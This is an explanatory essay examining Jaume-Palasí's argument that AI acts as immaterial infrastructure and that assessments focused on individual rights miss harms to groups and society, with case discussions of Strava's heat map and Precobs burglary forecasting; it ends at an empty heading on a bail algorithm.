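# Lorena Jaume-Palasí's essay "Why We Are Failing to Understand the Societal Impact of Artificial Intelligence"

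## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

*Why We Are Failing to Understand the Societal Impact of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2019 essay by Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a Spanish researcher in legal philosophy and the ethics of automation. It appeared in *Social Research* (vol. 86, pp. 477–498), the quarterly journal of the New School in New York. Jaume-Palasí argues that people judge AI mostly by whether it violates the human rights of individuals. She thinks this misreads what the technology does. By standardising and automating processes, AI creates infrastructure made of software instead of asphalt or copper. Infrastructure affects a whole society by distributing power, influencing who gets to take part, and shaping public space.

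Software that ranks job applications can illustrate Jaume-Palasí's argument, though the example is not hers. A human rights lawyer would ask whether the software rejected a particular woman because of her sex, a case with a claimant, a decision and a rule that forbids it. But if most employers in a region used the same software, schools might start teaching whatever scores well, people with unusual careers might stop applying, and a few programmers might have more influence over the local labour market than the local council has. Perhaps no applicant would have suffered anything that a court would recognise as a wrong. Jaume-Palasí argues that the usual scrutiny of AI would catch the woman's case but includes hardly any way to detect the effects on the region.

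She puts the point more strongly in the abstract, where she writes that AI is "disrupting society by disrupting the concept of infrastructure" because it appears in sectors where nobody used to think in terms of infrastructure. This is a broad claim, and the abstract is too short to defend it.

### The two texts

The 2019 claims discussed here come from the abstract on Social Research's issue page, *Algorithms* (2019). The fuller reasoning comes from *Societies in the automation era* (2020), a separate essay by Jaume-Palasí in the Catalan magazine IDEES. The two texts make the same argument, sometimes in nearly the same words, but claims that appear only in the IDEES essay can't safely be attributed to the 2019 article.

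In the journal article's abstract, AI permeates sectors where an infrastructural dimension "was unthinkable", and Jaume-Palasí repeats the phrase almost word for word in IDEES. In both texts, infrastructure distributes power, sets the conditions for inclusion and shapes a society's space. The magazine posted its version on 19 February 2020, eight months after the journal issue, and last changed it six days later. But one of its footnotes cites a newspaper article that Jaume-Palasí consulted on 4 January 2019, so she was probably working on at least some of this material before the journal article appeared.

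The Spanish version, *Las sociedades en la era de la automatización*, has a second name under the title, Araya Peralta, which makes the essay look co-written. Peralta is an artist and illustrator, born in Venezuela and based in Barcelona, who according to IDEES's note on Araya Peralta made the illustrations for issue 48, the magazine's special issue on AI. The IDEES editorial for that issue credits the argument to Jaume-Palasí alone. (The publisher is the Center for Contemporary Studies, a think tank of the Government of Catalonia. Its editors called her argument "a very interesting point of view indeed" and left it there.)

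### Four terms

*Individual harm* means a wrongful setback to the interests of an identifiable person. For example, a landlord refuses a tenant because of her surname, or a patient's medical records leak. Losing a job to a better candidate is a setback but not a harm in this sense, because it isn't wrongful.

An *impact assessment* is a structured examination of the likely effects of a project or system, usually done before anyone puts it to use. Its findings depend heavily on whose interests the examiners consider. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put the rights and freedoms of "natural persons" at high risk, so the examiners look for dangers to people. In an environmental impact assessment, they may start from a river or a valley instead.

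*Hard infrastructure* consists of lasting physical installations that carry people, goods and information, such as roads, cables and power grids. *Soft infrastructure* consists of the institutions and procedures that keep a country's economy, health, education and administration working. The road to a hospital is hard infrastructure, and the procedure for deciding who gets a bed is soft. Both categories predate Jaume-Palasí, who quotes the historian Dirk van Laak on the hard kind. In IDEES she treats stability as essential to both: the road stays in place, and the procedure works the same way from day to day. She adds a third category of her own, *immaterial infrastructure*, which is the layer of software that permanently mediates a process once someone has automated it.

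### The author

Jaume-Palasí's essay criticises the habits of AI ethics, a field in which she has worked herself. She co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that examines automated processes with social consequences. The Spanish government's list of its advisers on AI and big data, *Integrantes del Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*, and a RightsCon profile from 2018 or later both list her as its executive director. In 2018 she received the Theodor Heuss Medal for AlgorithmWatch. The citation, included in re:publica's profile of her, praises a nuanced view of algorithms and how they work.

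She later set up The Ethical Tech Society, another non-profit, which studies the social relevance of automated systems. In their biographies of her, OSCE, the European security organisation, and NEXT Conference call her its founder, while IDEES calls her a co-founder and says it was set up "shortly after" AlgorithmWatch. None of the biographies gives a year.

Her work for the Spanish government is easier to date. In November 2017 the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital announced a group of nine experts that included Jaume-Palasí (*Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*, 2017). The others came from universities, the United Nations and large companies such as the bank BBVA and the telecoms firm Telefónica. The group had six months to produce a white paper on AI, including a diagnosis of the growing use of data in public administration and business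 (ESMARTCITY, 2017). An order of 8 July 2020 in the BOE, the state gazette, created a further advisory council on AI (*Orden ETD/670/2020*, 2020). The profile of her on the site of Burg Hülshoff, a German literary centre, dates her appointment to the national AI council to that year, after both of the texts discussed here.

She has also worked directly on human rights. At the OSCE she chaired an expert group on hate speech, part of a project on how AI affects freedom of expression, and the OSCE describes her field as the social relevance and "human rights impact" of automation. So the essay is better read as a complaint that the rights approach is too narrow, from someone who has used it, than as a case against rights.

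### The journal issue

*Social Research* devoted two issues to algorithms, summer 2019 and winter 2019, and Jaume-Palasí's essay appeared in the summer issue. The journal's editor, Arien Mack, noted that it rarely devotes two issues to one subject. She did so this time because algorithms were already in wide use and people increasingly relied on them, so she thought it was time to take the discussion "out of the realm of technology" and into critical social inquiry. She hoped to make algorithms comprehensible to nonspecialists and to examine their effects on society and on how individuals live.

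The contributors did not agree on much. One considers AI through Hegel and ends with the idea of data as a new religion. Another warns that autonomous weapons could strengthen tyrants and weaken democracies. The abstract directly after Jaume-Palasí's is about bail and contrasts with hers. Its author reports that an algorithm predicts which defendants will flee much better than human judges do, largely because judges give too much weight to the current offence. That is good news, but Jaume-Palasí finds this kind of evidence incomplete. Comparing accuracy can show that the software beats the judge, but not how a court system changes once risk scores are a permanent part of every judge's decision about every defendant, or who then gets to decide what counts as risk.

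The article just before hers, "Owning Ethics" by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, is the closest to hers in subject. After a run of ethical and political crises, technology companies in Silicon Valley began to put serious money and senior staff into ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd call the people in charge of this work "ethics owners". These employees coordinate product design practices and review policies across the company. Critics outside the company are challenging the industry's basic beliefs, which Social Research's abstract lists as meritocracy, technological solutionism (roughly, the faith that social problems have technical fixes) and market fundamentalism. Ethics owners have to answer those critics with practices that mostly stay within the same beliefs. An ethics owner might get a team to test a product for bias before launch, but would find it harder to get the company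 to drop a profitable product because the world would be better without it.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd attribute the weakness of company ethics to the companies themselves. But if Jaume-Palasí is right, even a fully independent ethics office with no shareholders to please would overlook a good deal as long as it kept looking for harm to one person at a time.

### The ethics guidelines of 2018 and 2019

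By the time the essay appeared, statements of AI ethics had become common. The IDEES editorial lists several early ones, including the Asilomar principles, the ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, and a Barcelona Declaration that followed a debate in March 2017. Google followed with seven principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted five in May 2019. The main text for Europe was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published on 8 April 2019, after releasing a public draft in December 2018.

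Society does appear in these documents. Google's first principle was that AI should be socially beneficial, and the OECD's was inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. But these aims are rather vague, and they give an engineer little help in judging whether a product is socially beneficial. The parts about privacy, unfair bias and accountability are much closer to something an engineer could check.

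The European guidelines are the better test of Jaume-Palasí's complaint because they are longer and include a checklist. The experts drew four principles from fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to learn how a system works and why it reached a decision. They then set out seven requirements. Most of the detail concerns the individual affected by a system. Under the guidelines, developers should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment where a system could damage those rights, protect personal data, avoid unfair bias, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and provide redress when something goes wrong.

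One of the seven requirements, however, is "societal and environmental well-being". Under it the experts asked developers to look beyond individuals and consider the effects on institutions, democracy and society at large, particularly on elections. The European debate was therefore considering society by 2019, though it could fairly be criticised for having no method for doing so. In the checklist, the heading on society and democracy has a single question under it, which is whether the developer has assessed the system's effects beyond the individual user, for instance on people it affects indirectly. The checklist does not specify what to measure or what result would be bad.

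It is hard to tell how far Jaume-Palasí was responding to this document. In the abstract she names no guidelines, only a general "individualistic human rights perspective". The journal posted its issue page on 17 June 2019, ten weeks after the final guidelines came out, and given how slowly journals work, she had very likely finished most of the essay by April. She did know the European process first-hand, having belonged to the expert group for a time. Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, lists her as a member in its profile of her, and NEXT Conference lists her as a former member. Neither gives dates, so it is unclear whether she was still in the group when it agreed on its final text.

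A developer fills in the checklist for a single system, which is another limit that bears on her argument. The company that sells the ranking software in the example above and its competitors could all answer every question honestly and pass, without any of them being able to see how their products together were affecting the region's labour market.

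## Why does she call AI infrastructure?

In her IDEES essay, Jaume-Palasí argues that every process implies a system and a set of standards. People can express those standards in mathematics, and software can then carry out some or all of the process. The software becomes a "fine invisible layer" between everyone involved, which she calls immaterial infrastructure.

A hospital appointments desk illustrates the steps (the example isn't hers). The receptionist already follows standards, such as booking urgent cases first, though perhaps nobody has written them all down. To automate the desk, a programmer has to turn "urgent" into a score and decide how many points a fever is worth. Patients, doctors and receptionists then deal with each other through the score. A patient can no longer get an earlier slot by sounding frightened on the phone, which may be fairer or may be dangerous. The same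 is true in every hospital that uses the software.

Jaume-Palasí concedes in a footnote that data can't capture every social context, and this helps her argument. The step from standards to mathematics looks like the weak one, because some standards can't be expressed mathematically, such as the receptionist's ability to recognize a frightened voice. But if the programmer has to leave things out, then automating a process also changes its standards to ones that somebody has chosen.

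She concludes that AI "is not a product". She doesn't define a product, but she seems to mean something a buyer takes away and uses, with effects mainly on the buyer. The patient never bought the scoring software and can't return it. But "not a product" is too strong, because the same thing can be a product to its buyer and infrastructure to everyone who has to live with it. The hospital did buy the software from a company, much as cities buy traffic lights.

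### The marks of infrastructure

The argument so far shows only that automation puts software between people. To argue that AI is infrastructure, Jaume-Palasí names four characteristics that infrastructure usually has: it is stable, it is modular, it depends on other infrastructure, and individual households and companies can't provide it for themselves. Her claim that AI has "many of these aspects" is roughly correct.

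Stability is the hardest part of her argument to defend. She admits that AI's formulas and code change constantly, but argues that the layer they form is stable. The hospital might get a new scoring formula every month, but patients would still have to go through one. That is true, but it is a weaker kind of stability than a road or a court procedure has. People can plan around a procedure because it will work the same way tomorrow. If the layer is permanent but keeps changing, they have to depend on something they can't predict.

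She discusses modularity through Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, about the trial of the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps. The sociologist Max Weber had seen administration as democracy's way of securing equality before the law. Arendt, as Jaume-Palasí reads her, showed that when a state divided extermination into standard administrative steps, each bureaucrat answered for one step and could keep a moral distance from the result. Programmers also divide a process into steps, but they do so where the technology requires, which may not match how an office divides its responsibilities. At the hospital, one company might supply the data, another might train the model, and a manager might set the cut-off for urgent cases. If a patient with sepsis then gets an appointment in three weeks, it will be hard to find anyone who made that decision. The worry about divided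 responsibility is a good one, although genocide is a very extreme comparison and plenty of modular things, such as car factories, aren't infrastructure.

The test of interdependence is easy to pass. Telecommunications need electricity, and AI needs both, but a doorbell with a camera needs both too. The case would be stronger if other services depended on AI. Robbins and van Wynsberghe later argued this in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, where they said AI was becoming an infrastructure in its own right as well as a tool for improving existing ones.

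The last mark of infrastructure, that individuals can't produce it for themselves, comes from the German economist Walter Buhr's *Infrastructure of the Market Economy* (2009). Jaume-Palasí quotes him on bread, which satisfies hunger but isn't an infrastructure good, since "today everyone can bake bread for himself". She adds that a household can buy solar panels, but not the grid that guarantees a constant supply. By this test, much of the AI of 2019 wasn't infrastructure. A student with a laptop could train a model to sort emails or estimate house prices, though not build a social network with a billion people on it.

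Buhr puts less weight on this than she does. He calls it supplementary and treats meeting basic needs, such as water, light, health and mobility, as the decisive trait. His definition of material infrastructure also requires capital goods fixed to the ground, with an exception for communication satellites, so it would exclude software. In an earlier paper, *What is infrastructure?*, Buhr rejects defining infrastructure by its properties at all, because chemical plants and car factories are also long-lived, expensive and hard to divide. He defines it instead by what it does, which is to let people and firms realise their economic potential. Jaume-Palasí could have borrowed this definition too, since whether people need a system to find work or see a doctor matters more than whether its code is modular.

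### Foucault and the pedestrian light

Her main concern is power, which has little to do with any of the four marks. To discuss it, she uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term *dispositif*, usually translated as "apparatus". In a 1977 interview that IDEES quotes, he described it as a "thoroughly heterogeneous ensemble" of institutions, buildings, laws, administrative measures, scientific statements and moral ideas, held together by the relations between them. On this view, power works through the whole arrangement, including parts that don't look like commands. Jaume-Palasí treats infrastructure as its physical form, which is why she says that infrastructure distributes power.

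Her examples are streets. Nobody forbids walking in an American suburb that has roads but no sidewalks, but people there get around differently from people in Amsterdam, which has sidewalks and bicycle paths. A very short green phase at a pedestrian light may keep cars moving, but it makes crossing harder for older people. An engineer has to decide how long the light stays green, and any choice divides the available time between drivers and pedestrians. The engineer need not wish older people ill, and no individual pedestrian could point to a moment when someone refused them anything.

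Jaume-Palasí recalls that technical experts in the 1930s thought rational, efficient infrastructure could overcome subjectivity in politics. One speaker at an American conference described planning as a better way than fighting. By the 1970s, when Foucault was developing his theory, the public was openly disputing whether infrastructure was neutral.

The concept of the *dispositif* covers laws, science and morality as well as infrastructure, so it is too broad to distinguish infrastructure from anything else. But it gives Jaume-Palasí a reason to look for power in a setting like how long a traffic light stays green.

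### Social media

Social media is her clearest example. The software determines the interface, timing and format (text, pictures or video) of people's interactions. Speech rights and personal rights also apply to these conversations, so two sets of rules govern them at once.

Suppose a resident accuses a councillor of taking bribes. The law determines whether the resident may publish the accusation, while the platform determines how many characters it can have, how long it stays near the top of the page and who sees it. Whether a post is lawful therefore doesn't determine how many people it reaches, and a defamatory one may reach a million before a court considers the case. Jaume-Palasí argues that the software's rules have their own rationale rather than deriving from the legal ones, and that each system constrains the other. If parliament orders platforms to remove hate speech, engineers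 have to turn the legal phrase into something that software can detect, and the result will not match the statute exactly. She also says that an AI system optimises for a chosen value to the detriment of others. On this account, a feed tuned to keep people scrolling will do worse at something else, perhaps at keeping them informed.

In a footnote she says that each company has a monopoly within its own format, with Twitter offering something different from Instagram or YouTube. This is less convincing now that Instagram and YouTube have both copied TikTok's short videos. A platform's audience fits Buhr's test better than its format does, because people stay on a platform largely to reach the people who are there, and no household can build itself an audience.

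A more serious problem with the example is that much of it isn't about AI. A character limit is a line of ordinary code. Jaume-Palasí switches freely between "AI", "algorithmic systems" and "software", and her other long example, predictive policing, also depends largely on human decisions about categories and data. Her argument would apply to a payroll program as well as to a neural network, so her claim is about automation in general. Perhaps that doesn't matter, since a pensioner waiting for a payment won't care which technique delayed it.

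### Winner and Star

Other scholars had made parts of this argument decades earlier. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance. Relying on a biography of the builder Robert Moses, he reported that Moses wanted to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways in order to keep out the poor and Black New Yorkers who used public transport. Jaume-Palasí uses a very similar example, a tunnel too low for buses, but her references in IDEES include neither Winner nor Susan Leigh Star, the sociologist whose work on infrastructure is closest to hers.

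Unlike the bridge story, Winner's wider argument doesn't depend on what Moses intended. He notes that buildings and buses shut out disabled people mostly through neglect. His best example here is the mechanical tomato harvester, since as far as he knew, no one had ever alleged a plot behind it. The machine cost more than $50,000, and after its introduction the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

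The harvester is a difficult example for Jaume-Palasí's argument because it is plainly a product that a farmer buys, and it can still reorganise a region's economy. So a technology doesn't have to be infrastructure to have the effects she worries about. But infrastructure is also hard to avoid. A grower could at least refuse to buy the harvester, even if that might mean bankruptcy, whereas a job applicant can't refuse the employer's software.

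Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, wrote about things that most people find dull, including the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that doctors and officials use to record illnesses and causes of death. The list had codes for falling from a car or a commode but not from an elephant. These codes appear in medical software and on death certificates, and they influence where aid goes, so they are already immaterial infrastructure. Knox and Gambino (2023), in their anthropology encyclopedia entry *Infrastructure*, take for granted that the term includes software and data flows.

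Star also thought that a thing is infrastructure only in relation to what people do with it. A blackboard is infrastructure for the teacher but something to clean for the janitor. Graphics help most people use the web but get in a blind person's way.

Jaume-Palasí adds to this the claim that automating a process creates infrastructure, whatever the sector. She also uses the idea of infrastructure to criticise how people assess AI. This criticism is more original than the claim, and it doesn't depend on the claim being true in every sector.

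### Small models and large owners

A bakery might use a small model to forecast how many loaves it will sell. The model formalises a process and, in a way, comes between the baker and the customers, so it is infrastructure by Jaume-Palasí's reasoning. But the baker doesn't depend on it much and could go back to guessing if it broke. Jaume-Palasí never says how much people must depend on a system for it to count as infrastructure.

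Star's approach can fix this. Under it, a system becomes infrastructure as people organise their lives around it. Hiring software that starts as an office tool in one firm would become infrastructure once most employers in a region used the same software. Jaume-Palasí would have to give up the unqualified claim that AI is infrastructure, but the term would still apply to the cases that worry her.

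Another objection is that the word "infrastructure" makes private systems sound civic. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities govern streets and sewers through public law because residents share the benefits and burdens. Jaume-Palasí mentions monopolies but says little about who owns AI and what they want from it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American hearings on AI, follows Winner in asking what arrangements of power allow the technology to exist. It answers that almost every startup and research lab depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, adds that the pursuit of scale that led to this dependence was a choice.

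Thinking about infrastructure can still help identify its owners, as the law professor Julie Cohen shows in *Public Utility for What?*. She writes that whoever controls a road controls the traffic on it, while those who control mapping data can redirect people across a whole area and discourage certain destinations. In practice, whoever runs the platforms and data centres controls the data. Cohen also warns that regulating AI as a public utility would deal well with access but badly with how a system is configured. The short green light is a configuration problem, since everyone has access to the crossing.

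### General-purpose models and data centres

In 2019 most AI systems did one job, so calling AI as a whole infrastructure was more of a stretch than it is now. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give three properties of infrastructure: broad social impact, an essential role in daily life and a need for collective management. They think AI, particularly foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), arguably has all three. It is hard to deny that AI has the first two, but the third is a doubtful test because whether AI needs collective management is what they are trying to establish.

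The bread test also gives a clearer answer than it used to. A household can run a small model on its own computer, much as it can own a solar panel, but it can't train a leading model. Data centres now draw tens to hundreds of megawatts per site, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes figures showing that capacity under construction in North America roughly doubled, from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 at the end of 2023. Control of that computing power affects who can build advanced models and who has to depend on somebody else's, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies Star's ideas to the computing programmes, terms of access and benchmarks that outside evaluators rely on, and finds that these shape whose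 knowledge counts.

However, much of this concerns hard infrastructure. In *AI Is Infrastructure, Not Software*, Kennedy (2026) thinks AI is becoming infrastructure because it is no longer primarily about software, nearly the reverse of Jaume-Palasí's reason. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) is closer to her view. It treats AI as a largely invisible layer in how societies know and decide things, and says governments should look beyond individual applications.

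General-purpose models also don't fit the first steps of her argument, which starts from a process whose standards somebody puts into mathematics. A hospital can now put a chatbot on the appointments desk with a page of instructions, and nobody has to decide how many points a fever is worth. The chatbot will still treat some patients as more urgent than others, but by standards it learned in training, which no one at the hospital wrote and possibly no one could write down. Thousands of other hospitals may be using the same model. Such wide use makes the model more like a power grid than anything she could point to in 2019, but an inspector couldn't look up its standards the way one can look up how long a traffic light stays green.

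## Why does she think a focus on individual rights misses the harm?

Jaume-Palasí argues that software sorts people into groups, while Western law and ethics focus on what happened to a particular person. She thinks this mismatch is why the usual assessments of AI miss so much.

### Groups that feel personal

Jaume-Palasí argues in IDEES that personalisation is really a way of placing someone in a very specific group, so the first premise holds even when a shopping site's recommendations seem to be about you. An advertiser's software might class a woman among people who rent, cycle and have recently searched for cots, and show them all the same advert. She doesn't know she belongs to this group, and its members wouldn't see themselves as a group in the way that women or pensioners might.

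This fairly describes how most such systems work, since they predict what one person will do from what similar people did. But it doesn't follow that the harm escapes notice. If a bank refuses the woman a loan because of her group, she still doesn't get the loan, and she could complain. Jaume-Palasí needs to explain why people in the woman's position can't or won't complain. She gives no reason herself, though she cites the privacy scholar Bart van der Sloot for the claim that these systems mainly discriminate against collectives.

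In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) gives three reasons. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may not be able to prove it. Each person's harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Or they may have consented in return for something they wanted, although one person's data can help a company target someone who never consented. Smuha also cites van der Sloot and van Schendel's argument that a legal regime that handles data harms only one individual at a time can leave their causes in place. If the woman sued and got her loan, the bank might keep using the same formula for everyone else.

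### Hobbes, monkeys and dogs

The second premise concerns *methodological individualism*, which here means the habit in law and ethics of treating the individual as the unit for judging harm and legitimacy. To explain its history, Jaume-Palasí writes that in older political theory a good society depended on morally good citizens, so people had duties first and their rights followed from those duties. Constitutionalism reversed this order. A state became legitimate by protecting individuals' fundamental rights, and duties followed from those rights.

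She thinks this reversal obscured what the state was for. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes described people giving up their right to do anything they liked in order to escape a war of all against all. On her reading, rights existed to make peace and cooperation possible. Later theorists worked so hard to show rational individuals what they would gain from the social contract that they lost sight of this purpose.

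Hobbes is a strange source for her to cite, because many readers consider him a founder of the individualism she criticises. In the passage she quotes, a man lays down his right for the sake of peace "and defence of himselfe", so his own safety is part of the reason. The move from duties to rights was also less clear-cut than she suggests. Magna Carta gave free men protections against the English king in 1215, long before modern constitutions, and modern constitutions still impose duties. Germany's obliges owners to use their property for the public good as well as their own.

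So her statement that democracies "do not understand collectives" is an exaggeration, as she concedes by naming labour law as an exception. But her argument can hold even if she is wrong about Hobbes's influence, provided that courts today hear only people who can show that they suffered personally.

She also argues that individual autonomy depends on social structure, using animals as examples. Among vervet monkeys, dominant females eat first and for longer. A domestic dog eats alone and doesn't share, but a human decides when it eats. Someone who looked only at individual benefits would call an animal the freest if it ate first and as much as it wanted, even if it lived in a kennel.

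The comparison works against measuring freedom by benefits but less well against rights, because what the dog seems to lack is an individual right, the right to leave. Jaume-Palasí could answer that this right is little use to a dog with nowhere else to live. That is probably the best version of her point, and it makes social structure a condition for using rights rather than an alternative to them.

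### Strava's map

Her first case is Strava, an app that runners and cyclists use to record their routes. In November 2017 the company published a world map of its users' activity, with their names removed. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that military bases were visible on it. He explains in *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nobody could tell a soldier's run from a civilian's where the app was popular, but in many war zones hardly anyone but soldiers used it. The map therefore showed their jogging trails and patrol routes, and which buildings on a base were busiest.

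Strava's chief executive said the company had respected users' privacy choices, including the option to stay off the map, according to a letter from two American senators (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Sens. Coons, Flake press Strava CEO on privacy, data-security failures*, 2018). The case best supports Jaume-Palasí here, because a soldier who opted out was still exposed if the rest of the unit kept running around the fence. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned location features on all devices in operational areas, rather than leaving the matter to each soldier's settings (Garamone, *New DoD Policy Prohibits GPS-Enabled Devices in Deployed Settings*, 2018).

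But Strava's users were less anonymous than she implies. Ruser reports that within days people were using Strava's other public data to identify individuals who regularly ran a route near a base at Mosul Dam in Iraq, and to see where else they had exercised. The senators also complained about cross-referencing. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that in quiet places a line on the map could be the path of one soldier. An ordinary privacy review, which she finds too narrow, should have caught that part of the problem.

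It is also unclear how much damage the map did. Ewan Lawson, a defence analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018), called it serious but thought commercial satellite images had already given interested parties a good idea of the locations.

### Forecasting burglaries

In Jaume-Palasí's second case, police in several German states used software to predict burglaries. She writes that the data protection authorities permitted it because it processed no personal data and so fell outside their jurisdiction.

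One such program is Precobs, which the police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe first tried in 2015. It relies on the observation that one burglary often leads to another nearby soon afterwards. The program compares a new burglary's time, place, method and type of building with past cases and may then raise an alarm, usually for the area within 500 metres over the next seven days. Police patrol that area more heavily. In Bavaria, according to the state government, the forecasts covered a district or a few streets, never an address, and the police kept the areas secret to avoid warning burglars, so residents couldn't find out either.

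Her account of the authorities is partly right. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), a press release from that state's data protection commissioner, confirms that the office had judged Precobs legally permissible. But the office had followed the project from the start, and the commissioner, Stefan Brink, criticised it. He called for proof of a clear gain in security and said that not everything lawful is sensible. Like her, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union objects in *Predictive Policing* that data protection commissioners generally treat such software as harmless because the forecasts use no personal data.

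The software itself did not achieve much. After the first trial, Brink's office noted that burglaries had fallen slightly, but also in areas without the software. The police stopped using Precobs when the licence ran out at the end of 2016, partly because the results were unclear, and then tested it again in 2017 and 2018.

This time they acted on a random selection of the alarms and withheld the rest, which made the test much better. In *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, Gerstner and Dohse (2023) estimated that acting on an alarm prevented about 0.29 further burglaries, after adjusting for other factors. Withheld alarms were followed by about 0.42 further burglaries on average, so the reduction was large in proportion but small in absolute terms. The police in Stuttgart spent around 79 hours on each alarm. At the average effect, preventing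 one burglary took them roughly 270 hours. The researchers called the effects "very moderate" and couldn't rule out that the burglars had gone to the next town.

Their finding about police time matters more for Jaume-Palasí's argument. Police time in the alarm areas rose by 100 to 125 per cent, compared with about 30 or 75 per cent after burglaries without an active alarm, depending on the comparison, so the software did change where the police went. The effect on the areas is unknown because the researchers only measured burglaries and police time and interviewed four officers. Jaume-Palasí asks whether residents would feel safer or whether those who could afford it would move out. The think tank interface raised a similar worry in a 2018 policy brief, that a heavy police presence might lower a neighbourhood's economic standing.

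Gerstner and Dohse's report, completed in December 2022, described Precobs as still in use in parts of Bavaria and some Swiss cantons. AlgorithmWatch reported that the canton of Basel-Landschaft had dropped it in 2020, and found no link between the software and falling burglary numbers in Switzerland. It is uncertain whether any German police force still uses Precobs.

### Two districts

A forecast without personal data can still treat people unequally. In an invented example, two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 burglaries in a year. Victims report 80 of them in Northside but only 40 in Southside, perhaps because fewer people in Southside have insurance or trust the police. If police assign patrols in proportion to reports, Northside gets two thirds of the patrols with half of the burglaries, although nobody has made a decision about any individual resident.

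The gap could then widen. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes a feedback loop in which police record more crime where they patrol more, and the higher numbers bring more patrols. This loop is probably weaker for burglary than for drug dealing, since victims report most burglaries themselves. But if people in Southside stopped trusting the police and reported only 30 burglaries, their share of the patrols would fall from 33 to 27 per cent. On the other hand, if the extra patrols in Northside deterred burglars, reports there would drop and some patrols would move back to Southside.

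Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, which helps identify who loses. A Southside family might suffer individual harm if the police wrongly failed to send a patrol that would have stopped the burglar, though the family could hardly prove it. Smuha uses *collective harm* to mean the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, here all the Southside households with too little protection. *Societal harm* is harm to an interest of society at large, beyond the harms to its members. Even people in Northside, who benefit from the extra patrols, have an interest in living in a city where the police protect everyone equally.

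Jaume-Palasí uses "collective" for both groups and society as a whole. When she writes that systems discriminate against collectives, she means groups such as the Southside households. When she writes that AI affects societies "on a collective rather than individual level", she means the whole city. The difference matters because her premise about sorting supports only the worry about groups, and a court could in principle deal with a group by adding up its members' claims. To show harm to society as a whole, she needs her other argument, that AI is immaterial infrastructure which many people have to live with. That argument gives her complaint about individual rights its strongest support, and the sorting of people into groups supports it less than she seems to think.

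### Indirect discrimination

European law already has a way to deal with many harms to groups. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, without an objective justification, even if nobody intended it. Zuiderveen Borgesius finds that this covers many kinds of algorithmic discrimination, and since the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits indirect discrimination, the prohibition extends well beyond labour law. Jaume-Palasí is therefore wrong to suggest that the law has tools for group discrimination in only a few areas. If most people in Southside belonged to an ethnic minority, they might have a claim for indirect discrimination.

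They might also lose it. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when a bank's website refuses someone a loan, that person sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men. Southside residents would have the same trouble finding out where the patrols went. The police could then argue that sending patrols where crime is reported is a reasonable policy. If poverty were all that Southside residents had in common, the law might not help them at all, because Zuiderveen Borgesius does not count financial status as a protected characteristic.

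The fine-grained groups in Jaume-Palasí's first premise are even harder to protect. A shop could charge more to people who use a certain web browser, and discrimination law wouldn't prohibit this unless the browser was a proxy for something like ethnicity. Data protection law doesn't fill this gap. The statement that 80 per cent of people in a postcode pay their bills late is not personal data until somebody applies it to a person, and a forecast about a street is never applied to a person.

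She doesn't explain why it is wrong to treat such a group worse. Paying extra because of your browser is annoying, but people who use that browser haven't been excluded from jobs and housing for generations. A better explanation might start with what people lose. If every bank refused loans to the same odd group, its members would have a serious complaint, even if the group had no name.

### The social side of human rights

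Smuha thinks most human rights have a clear societal dimension, partly because protecting them benefits society as well as the person who holds them. Free speech, for instance, also benefits people who don't exercise it. Individual rights can also serve a broad public cause, and Smuha gives the example of the 2019 Dutch *Urgenda* case on climate change.

Jaume-Palasí doesn't want to discard human rights, though this is a good reply to anyone who does. She says that focusing on individual rights is "ironically detrimental" to those rights because it neglects the conditions people need to use them. Smuha partly agrees and doubts that private lawsuits are enough, because claimants usually have to show individual harm, even in cases like *Urgenda*. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights* (2022) attributes the mismatch to how noticeable the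 harms are, when they appear and what caused them. On this evidence, the rights are broader than Jaume-Palasí allows, but the procedures for enforcing them have much the same gap she describes.

### The bail algorithm

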